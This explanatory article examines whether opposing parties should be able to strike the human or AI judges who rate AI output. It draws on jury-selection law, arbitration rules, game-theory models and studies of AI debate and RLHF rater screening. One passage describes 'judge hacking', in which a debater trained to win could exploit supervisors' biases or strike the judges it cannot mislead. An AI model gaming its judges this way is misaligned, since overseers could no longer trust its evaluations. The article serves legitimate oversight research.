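# Letting opposing parties veto the human judges of AI systems

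## What does it mean to let the parties veto their judges?

Courts and arbitration bodies commonly give the two sides of a dispute some say over who will decide it. In AI projects, the developer or researcher in charge usually picks the people who judge the systems' output. Letting the opposing sides remove, rank or name those people would apply the legal practice to AI.

Two AI systems debate the factual question of whether United States policy in the 1970s restrained an existing market in supersonic flight or went no further than exploratory research. Each system defends one answer. Both can see what each of nine potential judges believes about supersonic flight. Each system removes three judges without giving reasons, and the remaining three read the debate and vote.

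Lawyers call such a removal a peremptory challenge, or strike. The nine people are the pool, and the three who vote are the panel. Each side also gets three strikes in American federal civil trials, under the section of the United States Code (2023) headed *Challenges*.

The supersonic claim comes from an experiment in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), in which people judged AI debates about ten little-known scientific and technical developments. Roughly half of the judges began with a false belief about the topic, for instance that supersonic aircraft never existed. The researchers recorded these beliefs and kept them from the debaters. If the debaters had seen them and been allowed to strike judges, each would presumably have removed the people who started out on the other side.

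### Where people judge AI systems

The most familiar use of human judgment is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its outputs. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, divides it into four steps. First, raters rank several outputs by some standard, such as harmlessness. Second, if more than one person ranked the same output, the developer merges the rankings, perhaps by majority. Third, the developer uses the rankings to build a reward model, a program that can score any possible output. Fourth, the developer adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring outputs. A rater's influence extends well beyond the outputs they saw, because the reward model also scores outputs that nobody rated.

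Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018 for situations in which the judge is less capable than the AI systems being judged. Two equally capable systems argue for opposite answers, and the judge decides which is right. The hope is that when both debaters argue as well as they can, each does best by telling the truth convincingly.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for an assigned answer while the judge questions it. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) gave the consultant the wrong answer half of the time. This imitates a worst case for RLHF, where raters cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. They concede that it makes consultancy a weak baseline, so they added a second comparison in which the judge answers alone.

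In Carro and colleagues' study, human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it. Consultancy left accuracy roughly unchanged (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Combining several judges' votes, with more weight for the confident ones, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. None of these figures is high for a choice between two answers, where guessing gives 50%, so which judges are chosen could matter a good deal.

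An evaluation panel rates finished outputs to measure how good a system is. Such panels can be small. *Trust or Escalate* (2024), a study of how closely AI judges agree with people, used 21 raters, and three to five of them compared each of 600 pairs of chatbot answers.

AI models also serve as judges. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a 2026 paper by Google DeepMind researchers, describes training debaters on mathematics problems with a language model assigning the rewards. In principle, the parties could strike a model as easily as a person, but no published trial appears to have let opposing sides strike the raters of an AI system.

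### Who the parties could be

In AI debate, the protocol already assigns opposing sides. Both debaters in the supersonic experiment were copies of one model, Claude Opus 4.5, so neither would have been better at choosing which judges to strike. But a debater trained to win is not rewarded for keeping competent judges. An AI system may learn to exploit the biases of the people who supervise it, which researchers call judge hacking. Strikes could give it another way to do this, because a debater with a weak case would try to remove the judges it could not mislead.

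A developer and an outside critic look more like ordinary litigants. Suppose a company reports that its model rarely gives dangerous medical advice, and a patients' group disputes the finding. If the company chose the raters, the group can blame the result on that choice. If the group could strike some of the raters, this complaint would be weaker, because the group could have removed those it trusted least.

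The parties might also be groups that disagree about how a model should behave, for example about which jokes about religion it should refuse to tell. A two-sided procedure suits such disputes poorly because they often have more than two camps. *Selecting Proportional Juries* (Takatsuji, 2026) shows how two litigants could each guarantee themselves a proportionate jury, but reports impossibility results for more than two.

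The same difficulty arises in practice in arbitration. FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms, also runs a forum for disputes between the firms and their customers. FINRA (2026) has proposed a rule for replacing an arbitrator after the panel is in place. Claimants with separate representation would have to agree on one joint ranking or lose the chance to rank a fresh short list.

### How much control a party can have

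The weakest form of control is the challenge for cause, in which a party gives a reason for removing someone and a neutral official decides (in American courts, the judge). In international arbitration, the ground is "justifiable doubts" about a person's impartiality or independence, a phrase from the model law that the United Nations commission on trade law wrote for states to adopt (UNCITRAL, 1985). FINRA's *How Parties Select Arbitrators* requires the bias to be "definite and capable of reasonable demonstration", and lists a firm opinion on the subject of the case as an example. Of the nine candidates in the supersonic case, an employee of the company behind one debater would probably have to go, and so might someone with a settled conviction about the claim, but someone who merely leans one way would stay.

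A party needs neither a reason nor an official's approval to strike a candidate. The US Supreme Court has described the purpose of strikes as eliminating "extremes of partiality on both sides". *Exclusion of Extreme Jurors and Minority Representation* (Moro and Van der Linden, 2021) starts from that phrase and compares two procedures. Under the struck procedure, both parties see every candidate before they strike anyone, as in the supersonic case. Under strike-and-replace, candidates appear singly or in small groups, and a party must accept or strike them without knowing who comes next. It may use its last strike on a mildly hostile candidate and then face a much more hostile one.

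Some procedures let the parties express whom they prefer as well as whom they reject. In the procedure economists call veto-rank, each party strikes some names from a list and ranks the rest, and the remaining candidate with the best combined rank is chosen. For a customer's claim of up to $100,000, FINRA sends the parties ten names. Each party may strike four and must rank the others. Two parties can therefore remove at most eight names, but a third party with its own four strikes could empty the list. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) generally uses a similar method unless the parties have agreed on another.

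When no one on a FINRA list of arbitrators is left to serve, FINRA appoints one at random, whom the parties can challenge only for cause. FINRA says these appointments "proved unpopular", and it now proposes to send the parties a new list to strike and rank instead. This is some evidence that parties who are used to a veto value it, but not that the veto produces better decisions.

With a shortlist, one party chooses the judge, but only from names the other has let through. In *On the Selection of Arbitrators*, de Clippel, Eliaz and Knight developed a version in which one side picks just over half of the candidates and the other chooses one of those. If the supersonic debate needed a single judge, one debater would list its five favourites among the nine candidates, and its opponent would choose from those five. If their preferences were exactly opposite, the opponent would choose the first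 debater's fifth favourite, who is in the middle of both debaters' rankings.

In the strongest form, each party appoints its own judge. Unless the parties agree otherwise, the model law as amended by UNCITRAL (2006) has each side name one member of a three-person panel, and those two choose the third. Each side can object to the other's appointee only for cause. Appointing judges therefore has nearly the opposite effect to striking them. In the supersonic case, each debater would seat its own keenest supporters rather than remove its opponent's.

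This ranking by strength is rough, because the number of strikes matters as well as the kind of control. In larger customer cases, for example, FINRA lets each party strike all ten names on the list of arbitrators with ties to the financial industry, so either party can exclude that whole category of judge.

A random draw gives nobody control over who judges, whereas vetting by one side gives all of it to whoever runs the project. Such vetting is common in AI. According to Coyne, OpenAI's researchers tested prospective raters for their 2022 model InstructGPT partly on agreement with the researchers' own rankings, with 75% as a soft cut-off. *Trust or Escalate* used 21 raters who had each scored above 80% on ten test examples that the researchers had designed. For its human judges, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) hired 30 workers whom a recruitment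 platform had vetted for reasoning skill, trained them for a week and then filtered them again. Much of this is ordinary quality control, which letting the parties strike judges would not replace. FINRA combines the methods. It trains and approves its arbitrators, draws each list at random, screens out known conflicts of interest, and only then lets the parties strike and rank the names.

### Four possible benefits

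Letting the parties veto judges might make a panel less biased, meaning its members lean less to one side before they hear the arguments. It might also make the panel more accurate, meaning it reaches the right answer more often. Open-minded people who know nothing about aviation could be unbiased and still wrong. Where a dispute has no right answer, as with the jokes about religion, accuracy doesn't apply.

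Representativeness is how closely the spread of views on the panel matches that of the pool. Cohen, Klement and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Selection*, measure it as the distance between the two distributions. Takatsuji uses a simpler test for a group that a party cares about. The group should get at least as many panel seats as its share of the pool implies, rounded down to a whole person. Legitimacy is whether the people bound by a decision have good reason to accept it. This differs from whether they do accept it, since people can accept a decision without good reason or reject one they had good reason to accept.

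One of these can improve while another gets worse. Suppose the nine candidates' chances of voting for side A's answer after reading the debate are 5%, 10%, 15%, 55%, 60%, 65%, 80%, 90% and 95%. Side A strikes the three lowest and side B the three highest, which leaves the people at 55%, 60% and 65%. Bias has fallen because every strong partisan is gone. But the three people likely to vote against side A were a third of the pool, and Takatsuji's test would have required one of them on the panel, which now has none. Moro and Van der Linden find a similar tension between excluding extremes and representing minorities in their model of jury selection.

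The strikes could make the panel more or less accurate. If the three remaining judges vote independently and the majority decides, side A wins about 65% of the time, compared with about 54% for three people drawn at random from the nine. This makes the panel more accurate if A's answer is true, but if B's is true, it cuts the chance of a correct verdict from about 46% to about 35%.

How strikes affect a panel's legitimacy depends on why anyone should heed the panel, and Coyne distinguishes three possible reasons. Raters may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. The developer is then entitled to vet and overrule them, and an outsider's strikes would be out of place. Raters may instead supply evidence, about facts or about what a community believes. On questions of fact, a strike helps if it removes a poor judge and does harm if it removes a good one. Or raters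 may have authority of their own, as a sort of "mini-legislature" for the wider population. Coyne says this authority rests on random or representative selection and on the developer's consent to be bound. Strikes interfere with the selection by removing people who were chosen at random.

Strikes do add some authority through consent, which is one of the grounds of authority Coyne lists. A developer and a critic who both agreed to the procedure and used their strikes have less excuse for rejecting the verdict. But their consent covers only themselves, and a model trained on the panel's ratings will also affect many users who had no part in choosing the panel.

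## How much does the choice of rater or judge change the result?

It matters who chooses the raters because raters often disagree. Developers already remove some raters because of this, and these removals can change the results. Debate judges disagree too, and a judge's prior beliefs can matter more than the debate.

### How developers screen raters now

Most screening tests whether a rater agrees with someone else. OpenAI's researchers wanted InstructGPT's raters to agree with them, and Coyne quotes their explanation that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They also graded applicants' written answers to sensitive prompts.

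The standard can also come from outside experts. *HPSv3* (2025), which studies people's preferences between AI-generated images, had 20 professional artists label 600 pairs of images. Applicants then had to match these labels on at least 16 of 20 pairs drawn at random. The artists' convergence rate was 80%, the same as the pass mark, so some of them might have failed the test.

Other developers compare raters with one another. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from the chip company NVIDIA, documents this in detail. Its dataset contains 40,476 comparisons between pairs of AI answers. Two contractors, Scale AI and Translated, supplied more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions. Raters needed a relevant degree to judge answers to science questions, work experience for programming questions and fluency for questions in other languages.

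Three to five people independently rated each pair of answers from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. NVIDIA then dropped any pair if any rater said that neither answer was valid. For each remaining pair, it kept the three ratings closest to one another. If those three were more than two points apart, it dropped the pair. Otherwise it averaged them and rounded to a whole number.

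Suppose five people rate a pair of answers −3, −2, 2, 2 and 3, where negative ratings favor the first answer. All five ratings average 0.4, which rounds to a tie, and NVIDIA does not train reward models on ties. But NVIDIA uses only the three closest ratings, 2, 2 and 3, which average 2.3. The pair therefore enters the training data as a clear win for the second answer, and the data does not show that two people preferred the first.

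Agreement between raters in the finished dataset was very high, at 0.89 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Wang and colleagues credit strict recruitment, quality control and filtering. But filtering for agreement is bound to raise the figure, so it is poor evidence that the raters made similar judgments.

The stated reason for dropping a contested pair is that the task was too subjective or that some raters had missed something important. A rater who missed something deserves less weight, but one who wanted a different kind of answer does not, at least if the model is meant to serve people like that rater.

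Even the choice of contractor may have affected the ratings. Scale AI's raters tended to call one answer clearly better, while Translated's raters mostly rated the answers as nearly tied. Wang and colleagues suspect that the contractors trained their raters differently. But Translated's raters worked on different questions, which may have been easier and so produced answers closer in quality.

Some developers exclude raters entirely, as well as removing single ratings. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), an earlier dataset in the same series, the contractor deleted the work of raters it deemed "untrusted" or who consistently disagreed with others. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026) had six people compare 120 pairs of answers to provide a standard for measuring AI judges. They excluded one person because his or her agreement with the other five was 0.49,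 compared with 0.56 among those five.

That is a small gap to exclude someone over. Casu and colleagues checked whether their choice of human reference mattered, using the pairs where both the person and the AI judge had picked a winner. The same AI judge came first whether they used the five people, all six or a majority label, but the order in the middle of the ranking changed.

*PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset about how AI agents should handle private information, instead requires raters to explain each rating in writing. A language model flags weak explanations. Staff review the raters with many flags and, if they confirm the problem, delete everything those raters contributed. This at least screens raters by how carefully they explain their preferences rather than by which answers they prefer.

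All of these methods work much like strikes that only the developer or its contractor can use, except that removals normally come with a reason.

### Removing inconsistent raters

A rater can disagree with everyone else and still hold a settled view, so a fairer test might be whether raters agree with themselves. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to two public datasets. In PRISM, people score chatbot replies. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored the harmfulness of requests to an AI system from 0 to 100.

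Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of nearly identical items that one person had rated, and called the scores inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. The typical PluriHarms rater was inconsistent on 37% of such pairs and the typical PRISM rater on 56%. One PRISM rater scored the same chatbot greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A PluriHarms rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to nearly the same request worded differently. People who had passed attention checks also gave inconsistent scores, so the usual tests for carelessness would not have caught them.

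Some of this inconsistency is harmless. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a PRISM rater had given conflicting scores to identical material. In 25 of them, they judged that the rater had no real preference, typically because the material was as bland as a greeting. Another 14 involved competing considerations. One person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, an answer that could seem either balanced or evasive.

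To see whether inconsistency affects the overall verdict, they calculated a ratio for each PluriHarms rater. It is the variation in the person's scores for prompts on one theme, such as privacy, divided by the variation expected if the same number of that person's scores were drawn at random from all themes. A ratio well below 1 suggests a stable view about the theme, while a ratio near 1 means that knowing the theme doesn't help predict the person's scores.

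The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict between harmful and not harmful on 18.6% of prompts.

That percentage may overstate the effect of the filter. In the simulation, panels of five from the consistent half of raters reached a different majority from panels of all raters on 17 of the 150 PluriHarms prompts, or about 11%. Panels from the inconsistent half did so on 11 prompts. The two counts add up to 18.7% of the prompts, so the percentage may combine them.

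A careful rater can look inconsistent on this ratio, because it compares scores for different prompts on the same theme, and those prompts can differ in how harmful they are. Someone who separates innocent questions about children from dangerous ones looks less consistent than someone who scores every request about children at 95 and every request about privacy at 20. Part of the 13-point gap could therefore come from raters who score everything on certain themes severely.

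Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether dropping these raters would produce a better reward model, but their data suggest that testing raters for reliability can change a panel's leanings. A party that wanted stricter verdicts on harm could probably get them by asking for a consistency test, without mentioning strictness.

### What a questionnaire can tell the parties

Parties with strikes would need some information about the candidates. The obvious source is a questionnaire about each person's background and opinions.

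Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether such answers predict inconsistency among 97 raters in PluriHarms. They found no clear effect of ethnicity, gender, age, education, income, politics, religion, social media use, experience of toxic content or any of three psychological measures. About half of the variation that the answers left unexplained was between themes, and only about a ninth was between people. The same person could be consistent on one topic and inconsistent on another. With 97 people, the analysis could have missed small effects, but it suggests that a questionnaire would do little to screen out inconsistent raters.

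A short trial would do better. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing raters some items twice, with at least 20 others in between, and collecting 15 to 20 repeats per person. They estimate that this would add $250 to the cost of a job with a $5,000 budget. Repeats would not reveal a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" when the developer means "informative", because that person would answer consistently.

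Questionnaires are better at predicting whether people will rate answers higher or lower. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports how 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated AI answers to prompts involving gender. In the paper's statistical model, men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did.

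But people within each group disagreed widely. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement about toxicity was 0.33 among conservatives, 0.35 among White participants, 0.39 among liberals and 0.44 among Black participants. A party that vetoed raters by group would often remove people who agreed with it and keep people who did not.

These leanings carried over into the models. Ali and colleagues trained seven fairly small models on ratings from different groups. Those trained on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points better on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings. Training on White participants' ratings rather than Black participants' improved the same score by 4.7 points, and training on women's ratings rather than men's improved the toxicity score by 3.4 points.

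How the ratings were combined mattered more. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on the majority's rating for each answer. A developer that let its critics strike raters but still decided alone how to combine the ratings would keep much of its influence over the result.

A questionnaire would therefore help each side remove people who lean the other way, but would do little to help either side remove people whose ratings are unreliable. This limits how much strikes can improve a panel's accuracy, because the parties can only base them on what they can see.

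### Disagreement that an average hides

Developers also have to decide when an AI model can replace human raters. They usually combine several people's ratings into one label, often the median, and measure how closely the model matches it. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) examined this practice in three sets of ratings from software engineering.

In one set, six people used a 0-to-4 scale to score 400 of the short messages in which programmers describe a change to their code. All six gave the same score to only 21% of messages for how well the message explained the reason for the change, and to 8.5% for how well it described the change itself. On nearly half of the messages, the highest and lowest scores were at least two points apart.

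On disputed items like these, an AI judge can seem to outperform people, partly because researchers often compare the AI with the median human rating but compare people with one another. A median is steadier than any single person's score. The way items are selected also makes people look worse, because researchers label an item as disputed when these same people disagree about it, which guarantees that they will score badly for agreement.

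He and colleagues made the comparison fairer by setting aside one person at a time and measuring that person against the median of the others. This reduced GPT-4's apparent advantage in judging how well the messages explained a change. When they put a person in the AI's place on a set of code summaries with only three raters each, that person also appeared to outperform the others on disputed items, so the pattern was not evidence that the AI judged better. Over all items, the best AI judge from each of the original studies fell below the human baseline, and newer models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 brought no consistent improvement.

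Parties choosing between human and AI candidates might well receive an agreement score for each. They would learn little from an overall score about how a candidate handles disputed cases, which are the cases they would be arguing about.

### Ratings that shift with working conditions

Vetoes can only deal with differences between people. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that a person's ratings may also depend on their state, such as strain after weeks of reading distressing material. Strained raters might, for example, come to favour answers that offer immediate and strong emotional validation.

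In their model, the reward model learns the average preference over all the states in which people rated. Suppose that rested raters choose a soothing answer over a measured one 45% of the time, and strained raters 80% of the time. If raters are strained for 40% of their work, they choose the soothing answer in 59% of comparisons overall. The reward model would learn that people prefer the soothing answer, though rested people do not. Collecting more ratings under the same conditions would only make that result look more certain.

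Checking whether raters agree would miss such a shift if they all worked under the same conditions, because their ratings would move together. Striking raters would not help either, because their replacements would come from the same strained pool. This remains a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit and testable predictions but have no rating data of their own, and most public evidence of strain is about content moderators, not people who compare chatbot answers.

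### Debate judges with opposing beliefs

Most debate experiments use questions with one correct answer, so researchers can measure which judges are right as well as how much they disagree. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) screened 650 people, partly by their beliefs about COVID-19, and chose 68 as judges, 34 with mainstream beliefs and 34 who were sceptical.

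The judges assessed factual claims, such as that home-made cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. Copies of GPT-4o acted as the debaters and as the consultant, which was assigned the wrong answer about half the time. Debates and consultations both ran for three rounds, and the judge could ask questions. After removing poor-quality work, Rahman and colleagues had 448 of each.

Carro and colleagues sorted people by their starting belief about the topic itself and collected 507 human judgments over five experiments. The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% comes from one of these experiments, in which 92 people each read a single debate. Another 80 people took part in consultancy. The table gives the accuracy of each group in the two studies.

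| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims: mainstream beliefs | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| COVID-19 claims: sceptical beliefs | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| Scientific and technical claims: true starting belief | 61.7% | 70.2% | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Scientific and technical claims: false starting belief | 20.0% | 44.4% | 37.5% | 34.4% |

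In the COVID-19 debates, the choice between mainstream and sceptical judges made almost no difference. The two groups' accuracy differed by about two points both before and after debate, and each group gained about seven points. Across both groups, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

Mainstream judges lost 7.5 points under consultancy, while sceptics gained 5. As a result, debate was 15.2 points ahead of consultancy for mainstream judges but only 4.7 points ahead for sceptics, and the smaller lead was not statistically significant.

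Much of the difference comes from judges who began with the right answer and then faced a consultant arguing for the wrong one. At the end of these sessions, 39.5% of the mainstream judges' answers were still right, compared with 60.9% of the sceptics'. A developer that excluded sceptics to get better judges could therefore have ended up with worse ones. This conclusion is tentative, because the overall difference between the groups in consultancy was not statistically significant once Rahman and colleagues adjusted for political views and experience with AI.

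In Carro and colleagues' debates, the starting belief mattered far more. People who started with a true belief were almost 42 points ahead of people who started with a false one, and the debate narrowed that gap to about 26 points. Those who started with a false belief still did worse than a coin toss after the debate. The groups had only 45 and 47 members, and neither group's gain was significant on its own.

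The way each team chose its claims probably explains much of the contrast. Carro and colleagues wrote their claims so that a false general belief would lead people towards the false answer. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed can hardly believe that the United States restricted an existing market for them. Even so, people's general and specific beliefs matched only about two-thirds of the time. Scepticism about COVID-19 was a weaker guide to what someone believed about any particular claim. For example, a sceptic may easily accept that cloth masks perform poorly.

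The more closely a candidate's beliefs bear on the question, the more useful they are to a party deciding whom to strike. One well-chosen question about supersonic aircraft would reveal a good deal more than a general survey of attitudes, which might be nearly useless.

Carro and colleagues found that judges who reported at least 75% confidence after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges. The parties could not use this to decide whom to strike, because they have to strike judges before anyone hears the arguments. Confidence before the debate was less helpful. Judges who began less sure of themselves improved slightly more, but the difference could easily have been chance. Confidence after the arguments would not work as a signal in consultancy either, where average confidence rose from 57% to 73% while accuracy slipped.

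### How much one seat on a panel matters

Panels may magnify the effect of who sits on them. Carro and colleagues simulated panels by sorting 216 participants from other experiments into 72 groups of three, each of whose members had all read the same debate, and then combining their votes. With weighted voting, the figures were 45.8% before a debate and 65.3% after it.

The average combines groups with very different results. The debate raised groups in which most members began with a true belief from 72.2% to 86.1%, and groups in which most began with a false belief from 19.4% to 44.4%. The two kinds of group still finished almost 42 points apart.

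By a rough calculation, replacing one judge on a panel of three would lower the panel's accuracy from about 68% to about 54%, if the change left two judges with a false belief instead of one. This assumes that the other judges have a true belief, that all three vote independently with the accuracy in the table, and that the majority decides.

The actual groups differed by more than that. By simple majority, the mostly right groups scored 83.3% and the mostly wrong ones 41.7%. Some groups had three members with the same belief, which would widen the gap, and there were only 36 groups of each kind, so chance may have contributed. The subjects on which most people start out wrong may also be harder to explain in a debate. For these reasons, we can't attribute the whole gap to the choice of people.

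Discussion among the judges did not make up for a poor selection. In a separate experiment, people who read a debate and then discussed it in small groups were 63.0% accurate before the discussion and 62.2% accurate after it.

### Uniform and mixed panels of AI judges

Carro and colleagues tested diverse panels only with AI judges. They instructed each model to hold a true or false belief about the topic. The uniform panels were copies of Claude Sonnet 4. For the mixed panels, they used five different models and gave each judge a different demographic profile.

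When seven judges discussed a debate, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% in the mixed panels and fell from 50.9% to 48.1% in the uniform panels, though the fall was small enough to be due to chance. With three judges, the advantage of mixed panels was smaller and not statistically significant. Enlarging a panel from three judges to seven did not reliably change accuracy.

Judges in the minority account for much of this. In uniform panels of seven, outnumbered judges who were right gave up the correct answer 16.5% of the time, while those who were wrong switched to it 8.6% of the time. In mixed panels, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. Discussion did more harm when uniform panels of three had to reach a consensus, cutting their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

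Members of the mixed panels differed in both model and demographic profile, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Carro and colleagues also did not run the comparison with people. If human panels behaved similarly, strikes that made the members more alike could do harm once the members began to talk, even if those strikes removed the most biased candidates.

The choice of model also mattered. Debate helped people with false beliefs, but it reduced Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1% when the model was instructed to hold a false belief. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the same kind of instructions, improved from 3.5% to 20.2%. With no assigned belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while the much smaller Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A debater defending a false answer would want to strike GPT-5.2 and keep Gemma.

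No debater had that chance, because the researchers selected the judges in both studies. Rahman and colleagues came a little closer in a separate experiment with AI judges, which had profiles modelled on the human participants. The judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the judge's profile and 77.3% when they did not, so the knowledge did not help the debaters to mislead them.

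Those debaters were ordinary copies of GPT-4o without special training to win, and they could use the information they had only to adapt their arguments. With strikes, they could also have used it to decide who heard those arguments. If only the side with the false answer had strikes, it would try to assemble a group like Carro and colleagues' mostly mistaken ones, which were right 44% of the time. If both sides had strikes, each would try to offset the other's, and experiments in which researchers pick the judges cannot show how far either would succeed.

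## What do mutual strikes do to the make-up of a panel?

When both sides can strike, each removes the candidates who lean furthest against it, so the panel comes from the middle of the pool. Game theorists have modeled this process since the 1970s. Their models also show why strikes often remove minorities and how the remaining panel can still lean entirely to one side.

Suppose the developer and the patients' group who disagree about a model's medical advice must fill three seats from a pool of fifteen raters. The raters are numbered by their leanings, from rater 1, the most likely to side with the developer, to rater 15, the most likely to side with the patients' group. Each party has six strikes. The developer strikes raters 10 to 15, the patients' group strikes raters 1 to 6, and raters 7, 8 and 9 take the seats.

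### Strikes as a game

Brams and Davis set out the standard model in *Optimal Jury Selection* (1978). Each potential juror has a probability of voting to convict, which both lawyers know. Candidates come up one at a time from a large population. The prosecution wants to maximise the chance of a conviction and the defence wants to minimise it. If the jury must be unanimous and the jurors vote independently, the chance of a conviction is the product of their individual probabilities.

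This is strike-and-replace, and the hard part is deciding when to use a strike, given the seats still to fill and the strikes each side has left. Brams and Davis solved the problem by working backwards from the last seat. In their solution, the prosecution strikes anyone whose probability of convicting is below a lower threshold, the defence strikes anyone above an upper one, and a candidate in between takes the seat.

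*A Time-Sequential Game for Sums of Random Variables* (Sakaguchi, 1980) solves a version in which each side cares about the sum of the jurors' probabilities of convicting instead of the product. With one seat to fill, the two versions are the same. Suppose people's probabilities of convicting are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If each side has one strike, a candidate between 0.375 and 0.625 gets the seat. If each side has seven, only a candidate between about 0.47 and 0.53 does, because both sides can be more selective.

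Both sides also need the same number of strikes for the result to be balanced. In Sakaguchi's figures, the prosecution can expect a juror at 0.58 when it has two strikes and the defense has one, and a juror at 0.84 when it has seven and the defense has none.

The game is also simpler to play because the two sides never want to strike the same person and it doesn't matter which side decides first. Sakaguchi's proof assumes that an extra strike never hurts the side that holds it, which seems reasonable but is hard to prove.

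The struck procedure requires none of this calculation, because each side sees everyone and removes the people it likes least. *The Best Method of Selecting Jurors* (*The Judges' Journal*, 1990) describes how it works in court. To fill twelve seats with three strikes a side, the judge calls eighteen people and replaces any removed for cause. The lawyers then take turns striking names, and the jurors do not learn which side struck whom.

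In *To Challenge or Not to Challenge*, Brams and Davis (1976) had already argued for the struck procedure on these grounds. They thought a procedure that rewards mathematical calculation about timing might be unconstitutional, and that only the struck procedure avoids this problem.

### One seat and one strike each

Moro and Van der Linden extended the model by dividing the population into a minority and a majority with different leanings, then compared the two procedures. In their simplest example, the panel has one seat and each side has one strike. One person in ten belongs to the minority. Minority members' probabilities of convicting are spread evenly from 0 to 0.5, and everyone else's from 0.5 to 1.

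A random draw gives the seat to a minority member with probability 0.10.

Under strike-and-replace, the thresholds come from working backwards:

- If nobody has a strike left, the next person takes the seat. The average probability of convicting in this population is 0.7.
- If only the prosecution has a strike left, it strikes anyone below 0.7, because a replacement would be better on average. It can then expect a juror at 0.781.
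- If only the defence has a strike left, it strikes anyone above 0.7 and can expect a juror at 0.619.
- At the start both have a strike. If the defence uses its strike, only the prosecution will have one, so the defence can expect 0.781 and strikes only people above that. For the same reason, the prosecution strikes only people below 0.619.

Every minority member is below 0.5, so the prosecution always strikes a minority member who comes up first. A minority member can get the seat only after an earlier candidate has been struck.

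The prosecution strikes the first candidate 31.4% of the time. Only the defence then has a strike left, and it accepts minority members, so one gets the seat with probability 0.154, either as the next candidate or after the defence strikes somebody else. The defence strikes the first candidate 39.4% of the time. A minority member then gets the seat with probability 0.046, because the prosecution still has its strike and must use it before one can be seated. Weighting these two probabilities by how often each case occurs gives an overall probability of just over 0.066.

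Under the struck procedure, the lawyers see three people and strike the one at each end. The person in the middle belongs to the minority only if at least two of the three do, which happens with probability 0.028.

So strike-and-replace cuts the minority's chance by about a third, and the struck procedure cuts it by almost three-quarters. But in this example the minority members are also the extreme jurors, the tenth of the population least willing to convict, so the same figures show that the struck procedure is much better at keeping out extremes.

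### Juries of twelve

In real populations the two groups' views overlap, so Moro and Van der Linden also simulated juries of twelve under a range of assumptions. The struck procedure excluded extreme jurors considerably better than strike-and-replace in a wide range of cases. Strike-and-replace seated noticeably more minority members only when the two groups' leanings hardly overlapped.

A simple calculation shows why polarisation matters so much. Under the struck procedure, a panel of twelve with six strikes a side needs 24 candidates. Suppose that a tenth of the population belongs to a minority and that every minority member is less willing to convict than anyone else. The prosecution will strike minority members first, so one sits on the panel only if at least seven of the 24 candidates belong to the minority, which happens about 0.7% of the time. A random draw of twelve would include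 at least one minority member 72% of the time.

A larger minority gets a seat more often, but still much less often than under a random draw. If a quarter of the population belongs to it, at least one member sits in 39% of cases instead of 97%. But if the minority's views are spread in the same way as everyone else's, strikes based on those views do not change its expected share of the seats.

A developer choosing between the procedures would therefore want to know how closely group membership predicts ratings. The raters of gendered content in the last section disagreed widely within each group. With groups like those, the struck procedure would exclude more extremists with little loss of representation for any group. The loss would be greater if opinion split along group lines, for instance over which religious jokes a model should tell.

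All this assumes that the parties strike people for their leanings. If a party used group membership as a rough guide to leanings, it would remove more of the group's members than the model predicts. Finding out whether lawyers do this requires evidence from real trials.

### Panels that lean entirely to one side

Flanagan (2015), in *Peremptory Challenges and Jury Selection*, showed that under the two most common American procedures, strikes increase the chance that everyone on the jury comes from one end of the spectrum, even though they remove potential jurors from both extremes. Flanagan also proved that no strike procedure is guaranteed to make such juries less likely.

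Mutual strikes leave a panel of people with similar views, all from the middle of the pool. If the pool happens to lean one way, its middle leans that way too, and so does the panel.

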